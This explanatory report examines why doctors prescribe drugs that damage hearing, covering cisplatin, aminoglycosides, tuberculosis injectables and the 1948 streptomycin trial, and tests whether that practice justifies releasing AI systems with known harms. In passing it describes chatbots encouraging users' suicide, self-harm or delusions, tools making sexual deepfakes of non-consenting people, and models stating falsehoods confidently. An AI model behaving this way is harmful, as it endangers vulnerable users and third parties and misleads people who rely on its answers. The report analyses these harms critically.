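# Prescribing drugs known to cause deafness, and whether the practice justifies releasing AI systems with known harms

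## Why doctors prescribe drugs that can deafen, and the argument drawn from it for AI

Ototoxicity is damage to the inner ear caused by a drug. It causes hearing loss, ringing in the ears (tinnitus) or loss of balance. Many drugs can cause it, though most seldom do. Laurell (2019), in *Pharmacological intervention in the field of ototoxicity*, identifies the most important as the aminoglycosides, a family of antibiotics for serious infections, and cisplatin, a platinum-based cancer drug. Loop diuretics, which remove excess fluid from the body through the kidneys, can also impair hearing, usually for a short time. Doctors have known about the danger since the 1940s, when streptomycin, an aminoglycoside, came into use, and they still prescribe all three. Lindeborg, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *Prevention and management of hearing loss in patients receiving ototoxic medications*, estimate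 that platinum drugs cause over 500,000 cases of hearing loss worldwide each year and aminoglycosides cause over 50,000.

Doctors accept this toll because the illnesses are worse. Blood poisoning can kill a newborn within days, and an untreated tumour kills more slowly. Some people now use this kind of medical practice to argue that if doctors may give a drug they know will deafen some patients, then companies may release an AI system they know will hurt some people, provided that somebody limits and watches its use. The strength of that argument depends on exactly what doctors do and on what the drugs do to the ear.

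### The three drug classes

Hearing depends on a voltage in the cochlea, the coiled part of the inner ear that senses sound. *The Blood-Labyrinth Barrier* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) says that a potassium-rich fluid in the cochlea sits about 80 to 100 millivolts above the fluid next to it, and that the stria vascularis, a strip of tissue in the cochlea's outer wall, maintains this voltage by pumping potassium. Sound shakes the membrane under the sensory cells, which are called hair cells because they have fine bristles on top. When the bristles bend, channels at their tips open and potassium rushes in, creating a current that starts the signal to the brain.

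Aminoglycosides enter the hair cell through those same channels. Doctors use these drugs, which include streptomycin, gentamicin, amikacin and kanamycin, mostly against gram-negative bacteria, a broad group that causes many severe infections. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends gentamicin with ampicillin or penicillin for newborns with sepsis, and adults with cystic fibrosis receive aminoglycosides repeatedly for lung infections. *Mechanisms, prevention, and management of aminoglycoside-induced hearing loss in neonates and children* (Illamola, Sherwin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the drugs kill hair cells. Within hours, the drug builds up inside the cell to several times its level in the surrounding fluid, and it stays there for months. It binds to the machinery that mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy, use to make their proteins. Energy production falters, reactive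 oxygen species (molecules that damage the cell's membranes and DNA) accumulate, calcium floods the cell, and the cell dies. The whole sequence takes up to about three days in rodents and cultured tissue.

Hearing loss from aminoglycosides is permanent because mammals cannot regrow the hair cells of the cochlea. The kidney damage these drugs also cause usually heals. Gentamicin mainly harms balance, while amikacin and kanamycin mainly harm hearing. The effects vary even more between patients than between drugs. People with the mitochondrial DNA variant m.1555A>G can go profoundly deaf after a single standard course.

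Cisplatin reached the market in the late 1970s. Oncologists use it to treat tumours of the head and neck, lung, ovary, testicle and bladder, and several childhood cancers, including those of the bone, liver and nervous system, according to da Costa, Treister and de Melo Alves (2025), in *Ototoxicity in Cancer Therapies*. In the cochlea it generates toxic amounts of reactive oxygen species, which destroy hair cells and also damage the stria vascularis and the nerve cells behind it. The resulting hearing loss is permanent and affects both ears. Wojno, Cichy and colleagues (2026), in *Ototoxicity Associated with Antineoplastic Agents in the Pediatric Population*, point out that cisplatin kills tumour cells by binding to their DNA and that the same reaction sets off damage in healthy tissue, including the inner ear. Chemists therefore cannot simply remove the part of the drug that causes harm.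 According to *Cisplatin-Induced Hearing Loss, Oxidative Stress, and Antioxidants as a Therapeutic Strategy*, an estimated one million cancer patients received cisplatin or its relative carboplatin in a year, and about half of them would have lost some hearing.

Loop diuretics work differently and do much less harm. Doctors give the best known, furosemide, to people whose heart, liver or kidney disease makes fluid collect in the body. It blocks transporters that carry sodium, potassium and chloride across cell membranes in the kidney. *The Acute Effects of Furosemide on Na-K-Cl Cotransporter-1* explains that one of these transporters is also found in the stria vascularis, and that when furosemide blocks it there, the voltage falls and hearing fades. *Clinical Pharmacology of Furosemide in Neonates* describes a study in which researchers gave ten adults with chronic kidney failure 2,000 milligrams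 within half an hour. All ten developed tinnitus and went deaf for about 90 minutes, then recovered normal hearing. A few reports describe permanent hearing loss, which *Diuretic Treatment in Heart Failure* calls rare. The larger worry is that furosemide greatly increases the damage from an aminoglycoside or cisplatin when given with either drug.

### Why the reported rates differ so much

How many patients lose hearing depends heavily on whom one asks.

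| Drug | Reported share with hearing damage | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Aminoglycosides | 2% to 63% of children, depending on the study | Illamola and colleagues |
| Aminoglycosides | 40.6% of 1,386 patients | Lindeborg and colleagues |
| Aminoglycosides | about 20% with permanent loss, up to 50% in some analyses | Wojno and colleagues |
| Aminoglycosides | about 3% of newborns in low- and middle-income countries | Laurell |
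| Cisplatin | 49.2% of 3,224 patients | Lindeborg and colleagues |
| Cisplatin | 23% to 50% of adults, up to 60% of children | da Costa and colleagues |
| Loop diuretics | 3.3% of 878 patients | Lindeborg and colleagues |

Some of the spread reflects real differences in risk. Premature babies have immature kidneys and clear the drug slowly, a long course does more harm than a short one, and genes affect the risk too. But much of the spread comes from how researchers measure hearing loss.

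The cochlea sorts sound by pitch along its length, with high notes at the base of the coil and low notes at the tip. Aminoglycosides and cisplatin both damage the base first. For aminoglycosides, Illamola and colleagues give two reasons: hair cells at the base have more of the channels through which the drug enters, and they use more energy, so mitochondrial failure harms them more. The earliest losses are therefore far above the pitches that matter most for speech, roughly 500 to 2,000 hertz, and the patient may notice nothing. Ordinary audiometry, which measures the quietest sounds a person can hear at each pitch, stops at 8,000 hertz, so it misses damage that testing up to 20,000 hertz would find in the same patient.

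Reported rates of hearing loss also depend on how loss is defined. Under the criteria of the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association, a patient has a significant change if hearing worsens by 20 decibels at any one pitch. On the Brock scale, which doctors use for children on platinum drugs, a loss doesn't count until the child's threshold, the quietest sound they can hear, exceeds 40 decibels. A child whose threshold at 8,000 hertz goes from 5 to 30 decibels therefore has ototoxicity under the Association's criteria but is grade 0 on the Brock scale. Lindeborg and colleagues warn that another common scale, from the US National Cancer Institute, ignores high-pitched loss and so probably undercounts. At the other extreme, da Costa and colleagues cite studies in which up to 100% of cisplatin patients had at least some rise in their thresholds.

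It is also hard to tell how much of the hearing loss the drugs cause. Babies in intensive care have hearing loss at a rate of 2% to 4%, against 0.1% to 0.3% in ordinary nurseries. Many of them receive gentamicin, but they are also premature and very ill, and Laurell notes a suggestion that hearing loss in newborns on the drug may have other causes. So neither 2% nor 63% can be taken as the rate for children. Doctors know that these drugs injure the ear, and they know in fair detail how, but the reported frequency varies about thirtyfold between studies. A harm can be well established while its size is still uncertain, which will matter for AI, where the counting of harms has barely begun.

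### What makes the practice acceptable

Several conditions together justify a doctor in giving a drug that may deafen the patient, and this report calls them the clinical risk-acceptance model. The patient has an indication, meaning a specific condition for which the treatment is justified, and no safer drug would work as well. The doctor weighs the expected benefit against the expected harm for this patient. The patient, or a parent, learns of the risk and agrees to it. The person whose hearing is at risk is also the person the drug may save. The doctor keeps the dose within limits, avoids harmful drug combinations, has the patient's hearing tested during treatment, and reduces or stops the drug if damage appears. A regulator has to approve the drug before anyone may sell it, and the patient can get it only through a prescriber. This is the model at its best, and practice can fall short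 of it. Illamola and colleagues find a persistent gap between what the evidence recommends and what hospitals routinely do when they treat children with aminoglycosides.

### AI capabilities with known harms

A known harm is one that people have documented, in use or in testing. An AI capability with known harms is something an AI system can do, or tends to do, that has a documented record of hurting people or helping someone else hurt them. This excludes dangers, however grave, that people only predict from future systems. Doctors who prescribe gentamicin know it can cause deafness, so the comparison with AI is fair only if the AI harms are also documented.

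We use four cases throughout. The first is chatbots that harm vulnerable users. Bernstein's *From Bans to Recalls* (2026) lists suicide, psychosis and self-harm among the documented harms of companion bots, which are chatbots that simulate a friend or partner.

With AI models that find software vulnerabilities, as with cisplatin, the benefit and the harm come from the same property. A vulnerability is a flaw that can let an intruder into a program. When a model finds one, the program's owner can use the finding to repair the flaw, but a criminal can also use it to break in.

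Other tools make sexual deepfakes, realistic fake images of a real person naked or in a sexual act. That person is a third party, someone who neither uses the system nor agreed to its use.

The last case is models that produce false statements that sound as confident and fluent as their true ones. A user who asks about a medicine or a point of law often cannot tell the false statements from the true ones.

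The cases can overlap. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) describes a lawsuit involving both a vulnerable user and a chatbot that talked at length about treatment.

The harms of chatbots are less well documented than those of gentamicin. An article in Psychiatric Times (2025) gathered reports on about 30 chatbots from academic databases, news media and technology journalism between November 2024 and July 2025. Its authors knew of no systematic monitoring or research on chatbot harms. Such reports can establish that a harm occurs but not how often, because nobody has counted the users who came to no harm. Without a rate, it is hard to weigh the harms against the benefits.

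### The argument in premises

Spelled out, the argument from medicine to AI runs as follows.

1. Doctors knowingly prescribe drugs that permanently damage the hearing of some patients, and they are right to do so.
2. They are right because certain conditions hold: the need is serious and no safer drug would meet it, the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm, the patient consents, the person at risk is the person who gains, and doctors and regulators control, monitor and if necessary stop the treatment.
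3. The same conditions hold for some AI systems with known harms.
4. If the conditions that justify one practice also hold for another, they justify the other as well.
5. Therefore developers may release those AI systems under limits and monitoring, and governments should not ban them.

Few people would dispute the first premise. The second is open to argument, since some conditions may matter more than others or the list may be too short. For instance, a doctor has a professional duty to the patient, while a software company has no such duty to its users. If that duty is part of what makes prescribing acceptable, it belongs on the list, and the third premise becomes harder to defend. Even without that addition, the argument depends mostly on the third premise. A defender of release may argue instead that the conditions *could* hold for AI if companies and governments worked to meet them,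 but this supports only the weaker conclusion that release would be acceptable once they were met.

Nobody seems to have published this argument with ototoxic drugs as its starting point. The closest is a social media post, relayed by the news aggregator PulseAugur's *AI development needs chemotherapy-like regulation and trials*, which likens dismissing all AI to denigrating chemotherapy because it has side effects. The post credits chemotherapy with curing 80% of childhood cancers but does not mention hearing, although some children with cancer receive cisplatin, an ototoxic drug. The post, though a thin source, says chemotherapy is acceptable because independent reviewers regulate it and license it for specific indications. A general-purpose chatbot has no list of indications.

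Other writers argue from drug regulation in general, and most of them want more control over AI. Bernstein wants makers of companion bots to prove safety before sale, and wants recalls to apply to bots already on the market. University of Ottawa's *The cost of intelligence* notes that regulators withdraw a drug that causes too many adverse reactions, even if it is otherwise beneficial. BMJ's *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian or therapist* (2025) asks why AI health advice has no safety monitoring like that for drugs, and *Beyond Training* (2026) takes that monitoring as a model for watching AI systems after release. Others, including Senator Richard Blumenthal, see drug regulators as a model for AI oversight. Hoque criticises Blumenthal's proposal in *You can’t recall AI like a defective drug*. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) points out that drug regulators check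 both whether a product works and whether it is safe, and that without evidence that it works, there is no demonstrated benefit to weigh against the harm. Defenders of release tend to overlook this point.

So the same comparison has served to defend AI systems and to call for their removal. Both uses have a basis in medicine, which keeps cisplatin and withdraws other drugs, so comparing AI to a drug settles nothing unless the drug is specified. Ototoxic drugs suit the defender better than drugs in general. Their harm is common, often permanent and known to everyone involved, yet doctors still prescribe them, so if any part of medicine supports releasing a product with known harms, this part should.

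### When an analogy supports its conclusion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* distinguishes using an analogy to suggest ideas, for which almost any likeness will do, from using one to justify a conclusion, which takes more. The philosopher Mary Hesse, whose 1966 book the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarises, held that in a fruitful scientific analogy the parts on each side correspond and causal relations connect the parts within each side. In her example of sound and light, loudness corresponds to brightness and pitch to colour. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, stresses that even a well-matched analogy yields only candidate conclusions, which one still has to check.

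The analogy supports releasing AI systems with known harms only if AI shares the features that justify prescribing these drugs. A dose limit, for example, protects the ear because the injury grows with the amount of drug that reaches it. A company may cap the number of messages a user can send in a day and call the cap a dose limit, but it protects users in the same way only if the harm grows with the number of messages. That may be true for a lonely teenager who talks to a companion bot all night, but it is not true of sexual deepfakes, since a single image is enough to cause the harm.

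By the same test, some differences between drugs and AI can be ignored. AI systems have no chemistry and people don't swallow them, but neither fact affects why prescribing cisplatin is acceptable. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026), a report on a workshop whose participants often compared AI with drug development, describes a more serious difference. A drug has a stable composition, while an AI system changes with updates and behaves differently in different settings. This directly affects how benefit and harm are weighed, because a trial of last year's model may provide little evidence about this year's. The report does not conclude that evaluation is hopeless. Pharmacologists can show that a drug works without fully knowing how, and the same is true of AI, though its changes make this harder.

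An AI system may meet some of the conditions that excuse the oncologist but not others, and the four cases may have different results. If those conditions are missing for a system, the argument from medicine does not support releasing it. There may still be other grounds for release, but anyone who wants to release it would have to argue from those.

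## The need for the drug: serious illness and no safer alternative

Gentamicin is acceptable for a newborn with sepsis, but giving it for a cold would be malpractice. A toxic drug is indicated only when the illness is serious enough to justify the damage, the drug works against that illness, and nothing safer works as well. A drug can lose its indication when researchers develop a better one or find that the existing one doesn't work.

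Both happened to a group of ototoxic drugs that doctors had used for decades against tuberculosis.

### Injections for drug-resistant tuberculosis

Multidrug-resistant tuberculosis resists isoniazid and rifampicin, the two most important drugs against the disease. *Treatment correlates of successful outcomes in pulmonary multidrug-resistant tuberculosis* (Ahmad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) cites a WHO estimate of almost 600,000 new cases in 2016. Of the 99,165 people who began treatment in 2014, only 54% recovered.

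Along with other drugs, the patients received injections of kanamycin, amikacin or capreomycin, typically every day for four to eight months. Capreomycin is not an aminoglycoside, but it damages hearing too. Reuter, Tisile and colleagues (2017) reviewed the benefits and harms of these drugs in *The devil we know*.

As many as half of the patients permanently lost hearing. Published rates ranged from 2.6% to 61.5%, but most of the studies had not formally tested hearing, so the low figures probably missed many cases. The highest rate came from a small Irish group, 8 patients out of 13, whose doctors tested their hearing every six weeks whether or not they complained. A larger group in Botswana, with 270 affected patients, had about the same rate. Doctors already knew of the risk, having reported deafness from kanamycin as early as 1964.

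There was much less evidence of benefit. No randomised trial ever tested kanamycin, amikacin or capreomycin against multidrug-resistant disease. According to *Lesion Penetration and Activity Limit the Utility of Second-Line Injectable Agents*, doctors adopted amikacin and kanamycin because of streptomycin's record. Streptomycin had been tested in a randomised trial in the 1940s, in which 51% of treated patients improved on X-ray, compared with 8% of untreated ones, though after six months only 15% of the treated group were free of detectable bacteria.

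Most of the remaining evidence was indirect and came from comparing patients whose bacteria resisted the injected drugs with patients whose bacteria did not. In one analysis of 6,724 patients, treatment succeeded in 56% of the first group and 64% of the second. The injected drugs may explain the difference, but bacteria that resist one more drug may also be harder to treat for other reasons. A more direct analysis, which pooled data on 9,153 patients, found no link between receiving any injectable drug and successful treatment.

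So hospitals were giving patients a drug that was well documented to cause deafness, for a benefit that nobody had properly measured. Doctors had a saying, "better deaf than dead", and at least one hospital put the choice to a patient in nearly those words. Doctors who said this were assuming that the injection kept the patient alive.

Reuter and colleagues accept that as late as 2012 doctors had little else to offer. The US Food and Drug Administration approved a new drug, bedaquiline, that year, and WHO recommended it in 2013 and a second new drug, delamanid, in 2014. Both are tablets, and neither is ototoxic.

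Bedaquiline can lengthen the QT interval, a phase of the heartbeat, which can lead to a fatal disturbance of rhythm. More patients died in the bedaquiline group of an early trial, although investigators thought the drug was unlikely to be the cause. The case for calling it safer was that a monthly heart tracing shows a lengthened interval, and the effect disappears when the patient stops the drug, whereas hearing loss is already permanent by the time a hearing test shows it.

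Some specialists wanted to reserve the new drugs for the most desperate cases because they feared that wide use would lead to resistance. Reuter and colleagues answered that the risk was minor if patients took bedaquiline with other effective drugs, and that it was wrong to let living patients go deaf to protect unidentified future ones.

### Testing each injectable against none

The best evidence came from old patient records. Ahmad and colleagues collected individual data on 12,030 patients from 50 studies in 25 countries. They matched each patient who had received a given drug with a similar patient who had not, using age, HIV status, the state of the lungs, earlier treatment and other factors, and compared their outcomes. Bedaquiline was associated with 14 fewer deaths per 100 patients, and linezolid, an existing antibiotic that doctors had begun to use against tuberculosis, with 20 fewer.

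*Aminoglycosides and Capreomycin in the Treatment of Multidrug-resistant Tuberculosis* (Cegielski, Chan and colleagues, 2021) used the same records to compare each injectable drug with no injectable. It counted only patients whose bacteria were susceptible to the drug they received, which gave each drug the best chance of showing a benefit.

| Drug | Patients who received it | Cures per 100, against no injectable | Deaths per 100, against no injectable |
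|---|---|---|---|
| Amikacin | 2,275 | 6 more | no difference |
| Streptomycin | 1,554 | 2 more | 2 fewer (may be chance) |
| Capreomycin | 2,401 | 3 fewer | 4 more |
| Kanamycin | 4,330 | 7 fewer | 1 more (may be chance) |

Doctors had given kanamycin more often than any of the others. Amikacin did best, and it helped most among patients with the fewest alternatives. In those whose bacteria also resisted fluoroquinolones, one of the strongest remaining classes of drug, it was associated with 14 more cures per 100 patients.

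These data come from patient records, not a trial, and the comparison has weaknesses. Only 613 patients had received no injectable. A third of them had taken linezolid, against 3% of the kanamycin patients, and the matching accounted for how many effective drugs a patient received but not which ones. Kanamycin may look worse than no injectable partly because patients who received no injectable were more likely to take linezolid. *Short-Course Regimen for Multidrug-Resistant Tuberculosis* points to another bias. Rich countries with good supportive care tended to use amikacin, while poorer countries used kanamycin, and within the poorer countries kanamycin was not associated with worse results. *Injectables’ key role in rifampicin-resistant tuberculosis shorter treatment regimen outcomes* objects that the pooled analysis did not examine whether the injections stop bacteria from becoming resistant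 to the other drugs in the treatment, which may be their main use.

The objections make it doubtful that kanamycin lowers the cure rate, but they do less to justify using it. When a drug deafens up to half of those who take it, its defenders have to show that it helps, and the only substantial benefit they could still point to was a possible effect on resistance.

### What WHO dropped and what it kept

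WHO's *Rapid Communication* (August 2018) ranked the drugs used in the longer, 18-to-20-month treatment for drug-resistant tuberculosis by their balance of benefit and harm. It placed bedaquiline, linezolid and a fluoroquinolone in the top group. It moved amikacin to the lowest group, for use when doctors cannot build a treatment from higher-ranked drugs, and removed kanamycin and capreomycin from the list. The Stop TB Partnership (2018) noted that WHO had never before recommended treating the disease without injections. South Africa had moved to injection-free treatment shortly before.

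WHO cited a higher risk of treatment failure and relapse, not deafness, as its reason for dropping the two drugs. It kept amikacin, which raises the same safety concerns, on the condition that a laboratory test shows the patient's bacteria are susceptible and the clinic can provide high-quality hearing tests. Even then, WHO (2019) advised in its answers to common questions, doctors should avoid amikacin if they can put together an effective treatment from tablets alone. *Guide to detect and manage hearing loss* (Quelapio, Dravniece and colleagues, 2019), written for clinics, rules out any injectable, including amikacin, for patients whose hearing is impaired at the start of treatment.

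WHO told clinics that had a better drug than kanamycin to switch patients to it without waiting to use up their kanamycin stock. If a clinic had no better drug, a patient who was responding well and showed no sign of toxicity could finish the planned course with regular hearing tests. This exception mattered because the better drugs were scarce. CIDRAP's *WHO revises MDR-TB treatment with focus on oral drugs* reported that 89 countries were using bedaquiline at the time, but only on a limited basis. Whether there is "no safer alternative" depends on what a clinic can obtain for a particular patient, so it can be indefensible to prescribe a drug in one town that is still necessary in another.

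The formal guidelines limit the amikacin recommendation to patients aged 18 or over, and WHO (2022) rated the certainty of the evidence behind it as very low. WHO (2025) kept the recommendation in its consolidated guidelines and still advises against kanamycin and capreomycin. Few patients should now need any injection, because since 2022 WHO has recommended a six-month oral treatment called BPaL(M), made up of bedaquiline, pretomanid and linezolid, usually with moxifloxacin. It remains the preferred option, according to Treatment Action Group's *An Activist's Guide to Shorter Treatment for Drug-Resistant Tuberculosis* (2025).

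Medicine, then, also has prohibitions, or something close to them. WHO's advice is not legally binding, and its decision covered only one disease, but it told doctors everywhere to stop starting patients on two drugs that had been standard for a generation. The decision to drop kanamycin came 54 years after the first reports that it caused deafness, so knowledge of the harm did not prompt it. WHO acted on evidence that patients did no better with the drug, at a time when doctors had other treatments to offer.

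The premise that doctors are right to prescribe drugs that deafen some patients holds for cisplatin, but it probably did not hold for kanamycin in tuberculosis, at least in the later years. Everyone could see how serious the disease was, and people seem to have accepted that in place of evidence that the drug helped. Anyone who defends an AI system by pointing to a serious need can make the same mistake.

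### Writing an indication for an AI capability

WHO's recommendation on amikacin covers only adults with multidrug-resistant tuberculosis who are on the longer treatment, whose bacteria are susceptible to the drug, and whose clinic can monitor them.

The same kind of sentence for a model that finds software vulnerabilities might limit its use to people who maintain a program, want to find its flaws before attackers do, and have the staff to repair them. The need is real, but there are safer alternatives. People can read the code themselves or use older tools called fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input until something breaks. If the model finds serious flaws that these methods miss, there is a case that it is necessary.

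That claim needs evidence about final outcomes. When WHO reviewed the tuberculosis drugs, it set aside studies that reported only interim results, such as whether a patient's sputum was clear of bacteria at six months, because nobody had reliably shown that such results predict a cure. The number of flaws a model finds is also an interim result. People need software that attackers cannot break into, and finding a flaw contributes to that only if somebody repairs it in time.

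If the evidence is good, it justifies supplying the model to people who maintain software, but not to everyone, since most people maintain no software and some want to exploit the flaws. A defender of general release can fairly reply that maintainers are hard to list, because a volunteer unknown to any company may look after a small piece of code on which thousands of other programs depend. This is a reason to approve users generously, but it does not show that everyone needs the model.

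The obvious indication for a companion chatbot is loneliness, which can be a serious condition. The maker would have to show that the bot relieves loneliness, and does so better than a bot without the harmful behaviour would. If a version that never encourages users' delusions works just as well, the version that does is unnecessary, even if it helps users. Similarly, users need answers but not confident falsehoods, so a model that responds "I don't know" instead of stating a falsehood would be the safer alternative, provided that its other answers are as good.

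### The EU ban on nudification apps

It is harder to name a need that would justify a "nudification" app, which turns an ordinary photograph of somebody into a fake nude. The European Union's ban on these apps took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban comes from an amendment to the EU's AI Act that legislators adopted on 8 July, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

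*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the new provisions, which prohibit selling, deploying or using an AI system that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A parallel provision covers child sexual abuse material. The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

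For images of adults, only the consent of the person shown makes such a system's output acceptable. The provisions mention no artistic, commercial, scientific or other purpose that could replace consent. In medical terms, the legislators recognised no indication. Kanamycin treated a grave illness and lost its place in treatment because it did too little against that illness. A nudification app meets no comparable need, so the question of whether it was effective did not arise.

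The ban also applies to a general image generator if such pictures are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards to reliably prevent them. In *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, Kitson (2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards. A person using a general system breaks the rule only if they use it to make this material.

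The ban is in effect a necessity test. The safer alternative to an image generator without safeguards is the same generator with them, and if the safeguards leave its legitimate uses intact, nobody needs the unprotected version. WHO treated amikacin similarly, keeping it in use for clinics that could monitor hearing. But amikacin's continued use also depended on evidence of benefit in a named group of patients, whereas the ban requires safeguards on an image generator regardless of its purpose.

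Some people who oppose such apps still criticize the ban. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil-society groups, argues that legislators rushed the prohibitions and used the wrong procedure when the Act already had one for adding them. It also objects that companies may still export AI systems that are illegal inside the EU. The export objection is hard to answer, because if nothing offsets the harm to a woman in Dublin whose face appears in a fake nude, the same is true for a woman in Nairobi. WHO's advice on kanamycin, by contrast, went to every country and allowed exceptions only for patients with no better drug.

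### General-purpose tools and over-the-counter drugs

A defender of general release may argue that a chatbot shouldn't need a single indication, because people use a general-purpose model for thousands of things. Nobody demands one for a computer or a search engine, and people can buy some drugs without telling anyone why. European law also gives this argument some support. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended Act has separate rules for general-purpose models.

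Aspirin strengthens the comparison with over-the-counter drugs. Anyone can buy it, even though Quelapio and colleagues list it, in large doses, among the medicines that can damage hearing.

Aspirin is sold without a prescription, but the packet lists its indications, dose and warnings. Regulators allow this when people can recognise the condition themselves and the drug carries little risk at the dose on the label. People know when they have a headache, but someone slipping into psychosis while talking to a chatbot often doesn't realise it, and neither does a reader who has just received a fluently written false answer.

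The reply also abandons the argument's original comparison. Doctors accept cisplatin's severe harm because the need for the drug is severe. Aspirin's harm is ordinarily slight, so its use can be justified without a grave illness. A defender may compare a given AI system to either drug, but cannot use cisplatin to justify serious harm and then use aspirin to avoid having to show a serious need.

Doctors sometimes prescribe a drug for a use outside its approved indication, known as off-label use, and nearly every use of a general-purpose chatbot could be called off-label. But a doctor who prescribes off-label has found a reason to do so for that patient. WHO was stricter still about untested changes to the shorter, standardised tuberculosis treatment. It advised national programmes to try them only as research, with a written protocol, ethics committee approval, informed consent and regular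 monitoring. People ordinarily use chatbots without any of these safeguards.

The strongest version of the reply is that a general-purpose model may serve no single grave need and still do enough modest good, in translation, programming and homework, to outweigh the harm. That could well be true, but a total can mislead, as the tuberculosis records show. Researchers found no effect on treatment success when they grouped all the injectable drugs together, but when they analysed the drugs separately, amikacin appeared to help and kanamycin did not. The total for a chatbot could likewise hide a use that does mostly harm. If the company can stop the chatbot from coaching a suicidal teenager without making it less useful to programmers, its usefulness to them is no reason to allow the coaching.

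The case for release therefore depends heavily on whether a harmful use can be separated from the product's other uses. An image generator can refuse to undress people and still draw landscapes, so its ability to draw landscapes does not justify letting it undress people. Confident falsehoods are harder to separate because they can appear in any answer on any subject. If developers cannot remove them without making the model much less useful, they resemble cisplatin's damage to the ear, which comes from the same reaction that kills the tumour. The product's overall benefits may then fairly count in its favour.

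## How benefit is weighed against harm

A serious illness and a drug that works against it do not settle whether a particular patient should take the drug. The doctor still has to compare what the patient may gain with what they may lose. The simplest rule is to treat if the chance of benefit, multiplied by its size, exceeds the chance of harm, multiplied by its size. In symbols, treat if

*p* × *B* > *q* × *H*

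Here *p* is the chance that the drug gives the patient a benefit they would not have had without it, and *B* is the size of that benefit. The chance that the drug injures the patient is *q*, and *H* is how bad the injury is. Studies can estimate *p* and *q*, but not *B* and *H* in the same way, because people differ in how much they mind being deaf or dizzy compared with being dead. Rearranging the rule partly avoids this problem. Treatment is right as long as *H*/*B* is less than *p*/*q*, so *p* and *q* are enough to work out how bad the injury would have to be, relative to the benefit, before treatment became a mistake.

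### The 1948 streptomycin trial

The British trial that established streptomycin as a treatment for tuberculosis of the lungs provides enough numbers to apply the rule. The Medical Research Council, a government research body, published the results in *Streptomycin treatment of pulmonary tuberculosis* (1948). Crofton, one of the doctors who ran the trial, recalls in *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy* (2004) that Britain had few dollars and could buy only a little of the drug, so most patients would have gone without it anyway.

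The trial took patients aged 15 to 30 with acute disease in both lungs, for whom the only standard treatment was bed rest. After accepting each patient, the organisers opened the next in a randomly ordered series of sealed envelopes to learn whether the patient would receive streptomycin and bed rest or bed rest alone. Three specialists graded the X-rays without knowing who had received the drug.

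Within six months, 4 of the 55 patients on streptomycin (7%) had died, against 14 of the 52 on bed rest alone (27%). Crofton remembers 15 deaths in the second group, but *A statistical note on the analysis of the 1948 MRC streptomycin trial* (Armitage, 2009) gives statistics for the original data that fit only 14. Over those six months, streptomycin prevented about one death for every five people treated, so *p* is about 0.20.

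The main harm was to the balance organs of the inner ear. *Origins of Combination Therapy for Tuberculosis* (Kerantzas and Jacobs, 2017) reports that 65% of the patients on streptomycin had some trouble with their balance, so *q* is 0.65. Dividing 0.20 by 0.65 gives about 0.3. Treatment was therefore wrong only for a patient who thought damaged balance was at least 30% as bad as death. Such a patient would accept a 30% chance of immediate death to be certain of keeping their balance.

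Few people would take that gamble to avoid a spell of giddiness. Some might take it to avoid being permanently unsteady on their feet, but the 65% figure does not distinguish between the two. Crofton reports that the doctors did not think any patient's symptoms were bad enough to stop the drug. The patients' own views are unknown, as the James Lind Library's *Down and almost out in Scotland* points out, and the hospitals had not told them they were in a trial. The doctors had good figures for *p* and *q* but relied on their own judgement for *H*.

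Even *p* was less certain than it looks. The trial gave strong evidence that the drug saved lives in the first six months, but only a rough idea of how many. Armitage calculates that the difference in death rates was 2.72 times its standard error, a measure of how much chance alone would move the result. The standard error was therefore about 7 percentage points, and the true saving could plausibly have been anywhere from about 6 to 34 deaths per 100. That puts the break-even point between 9% and 52% of the badness of death.

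### What happened after six months

In the next six months, 8 more patients died in the streptomycin group and 9 more in the bed-rest group. Crofton describes the difference in mortality during this period as less marked, but the totals do not suggest that the benefit was already disappearing.

| Time since entering the trial | Dead on streptomycin | Dead on bed rest alone | Deaths prevented per 100 | Break-even badness of balance damage, relative to death |
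|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 of 55 (7%) | 14 of 52 (27%) | 20 | 30% |
| 12 months | 12 of 55 (22%) | 23 or 24 of 52 (44% to 46%) | 22 to 24 | 34% to 37% |

(The uncertainty in the second row comes from Crofton's extra death.) More of the treated patients had survived the first six months, so 8 deaths among them was still a lower rate than 9 among the others. The ratio of the death rates fell from 3.7 to about 2, but the rule depends on the difference between them, which if anything grew.

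Resistance also weakened the case for the drug. Bignall, Clegg and colleagues (1950) report in *Intermittent Dosage in the Treatment of Pulmonary Tuberculosis with Streptomycin* that resistant bacteria appeared in 35 of 41 cases from the first trial, usually within two months. Kerantzas and Jacobs give a figure of only 20% of patients, but Bignall and colleagues were reporting to the Council's own streptomycin committee, and their count agrees with the 85% in *Programmatic Control of Multidrug-Resistant Tuberculosis*. Crofton watched patients improve and then decline as their bacteria became resistant. The Council had planned to give the drug for six months but stopped after four.

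*Programmatic Control of Multidrug-Resistant Tuberculosis* adds that the long-term outcomes of treated patients were little better than those of untreated ones, so the weighing of benefit against harm depends on how long patients are followed. If the drug ultimately saved 5 lives per 100 instead of 20, the break-even point would drop from 30% to under 8%, and many more patients could reasonably have refused it. Postponing a death by a year or two is also a smaller benefit than preventing it, so *B* shrinks along with *p*, while any permanent hearing loss remains.

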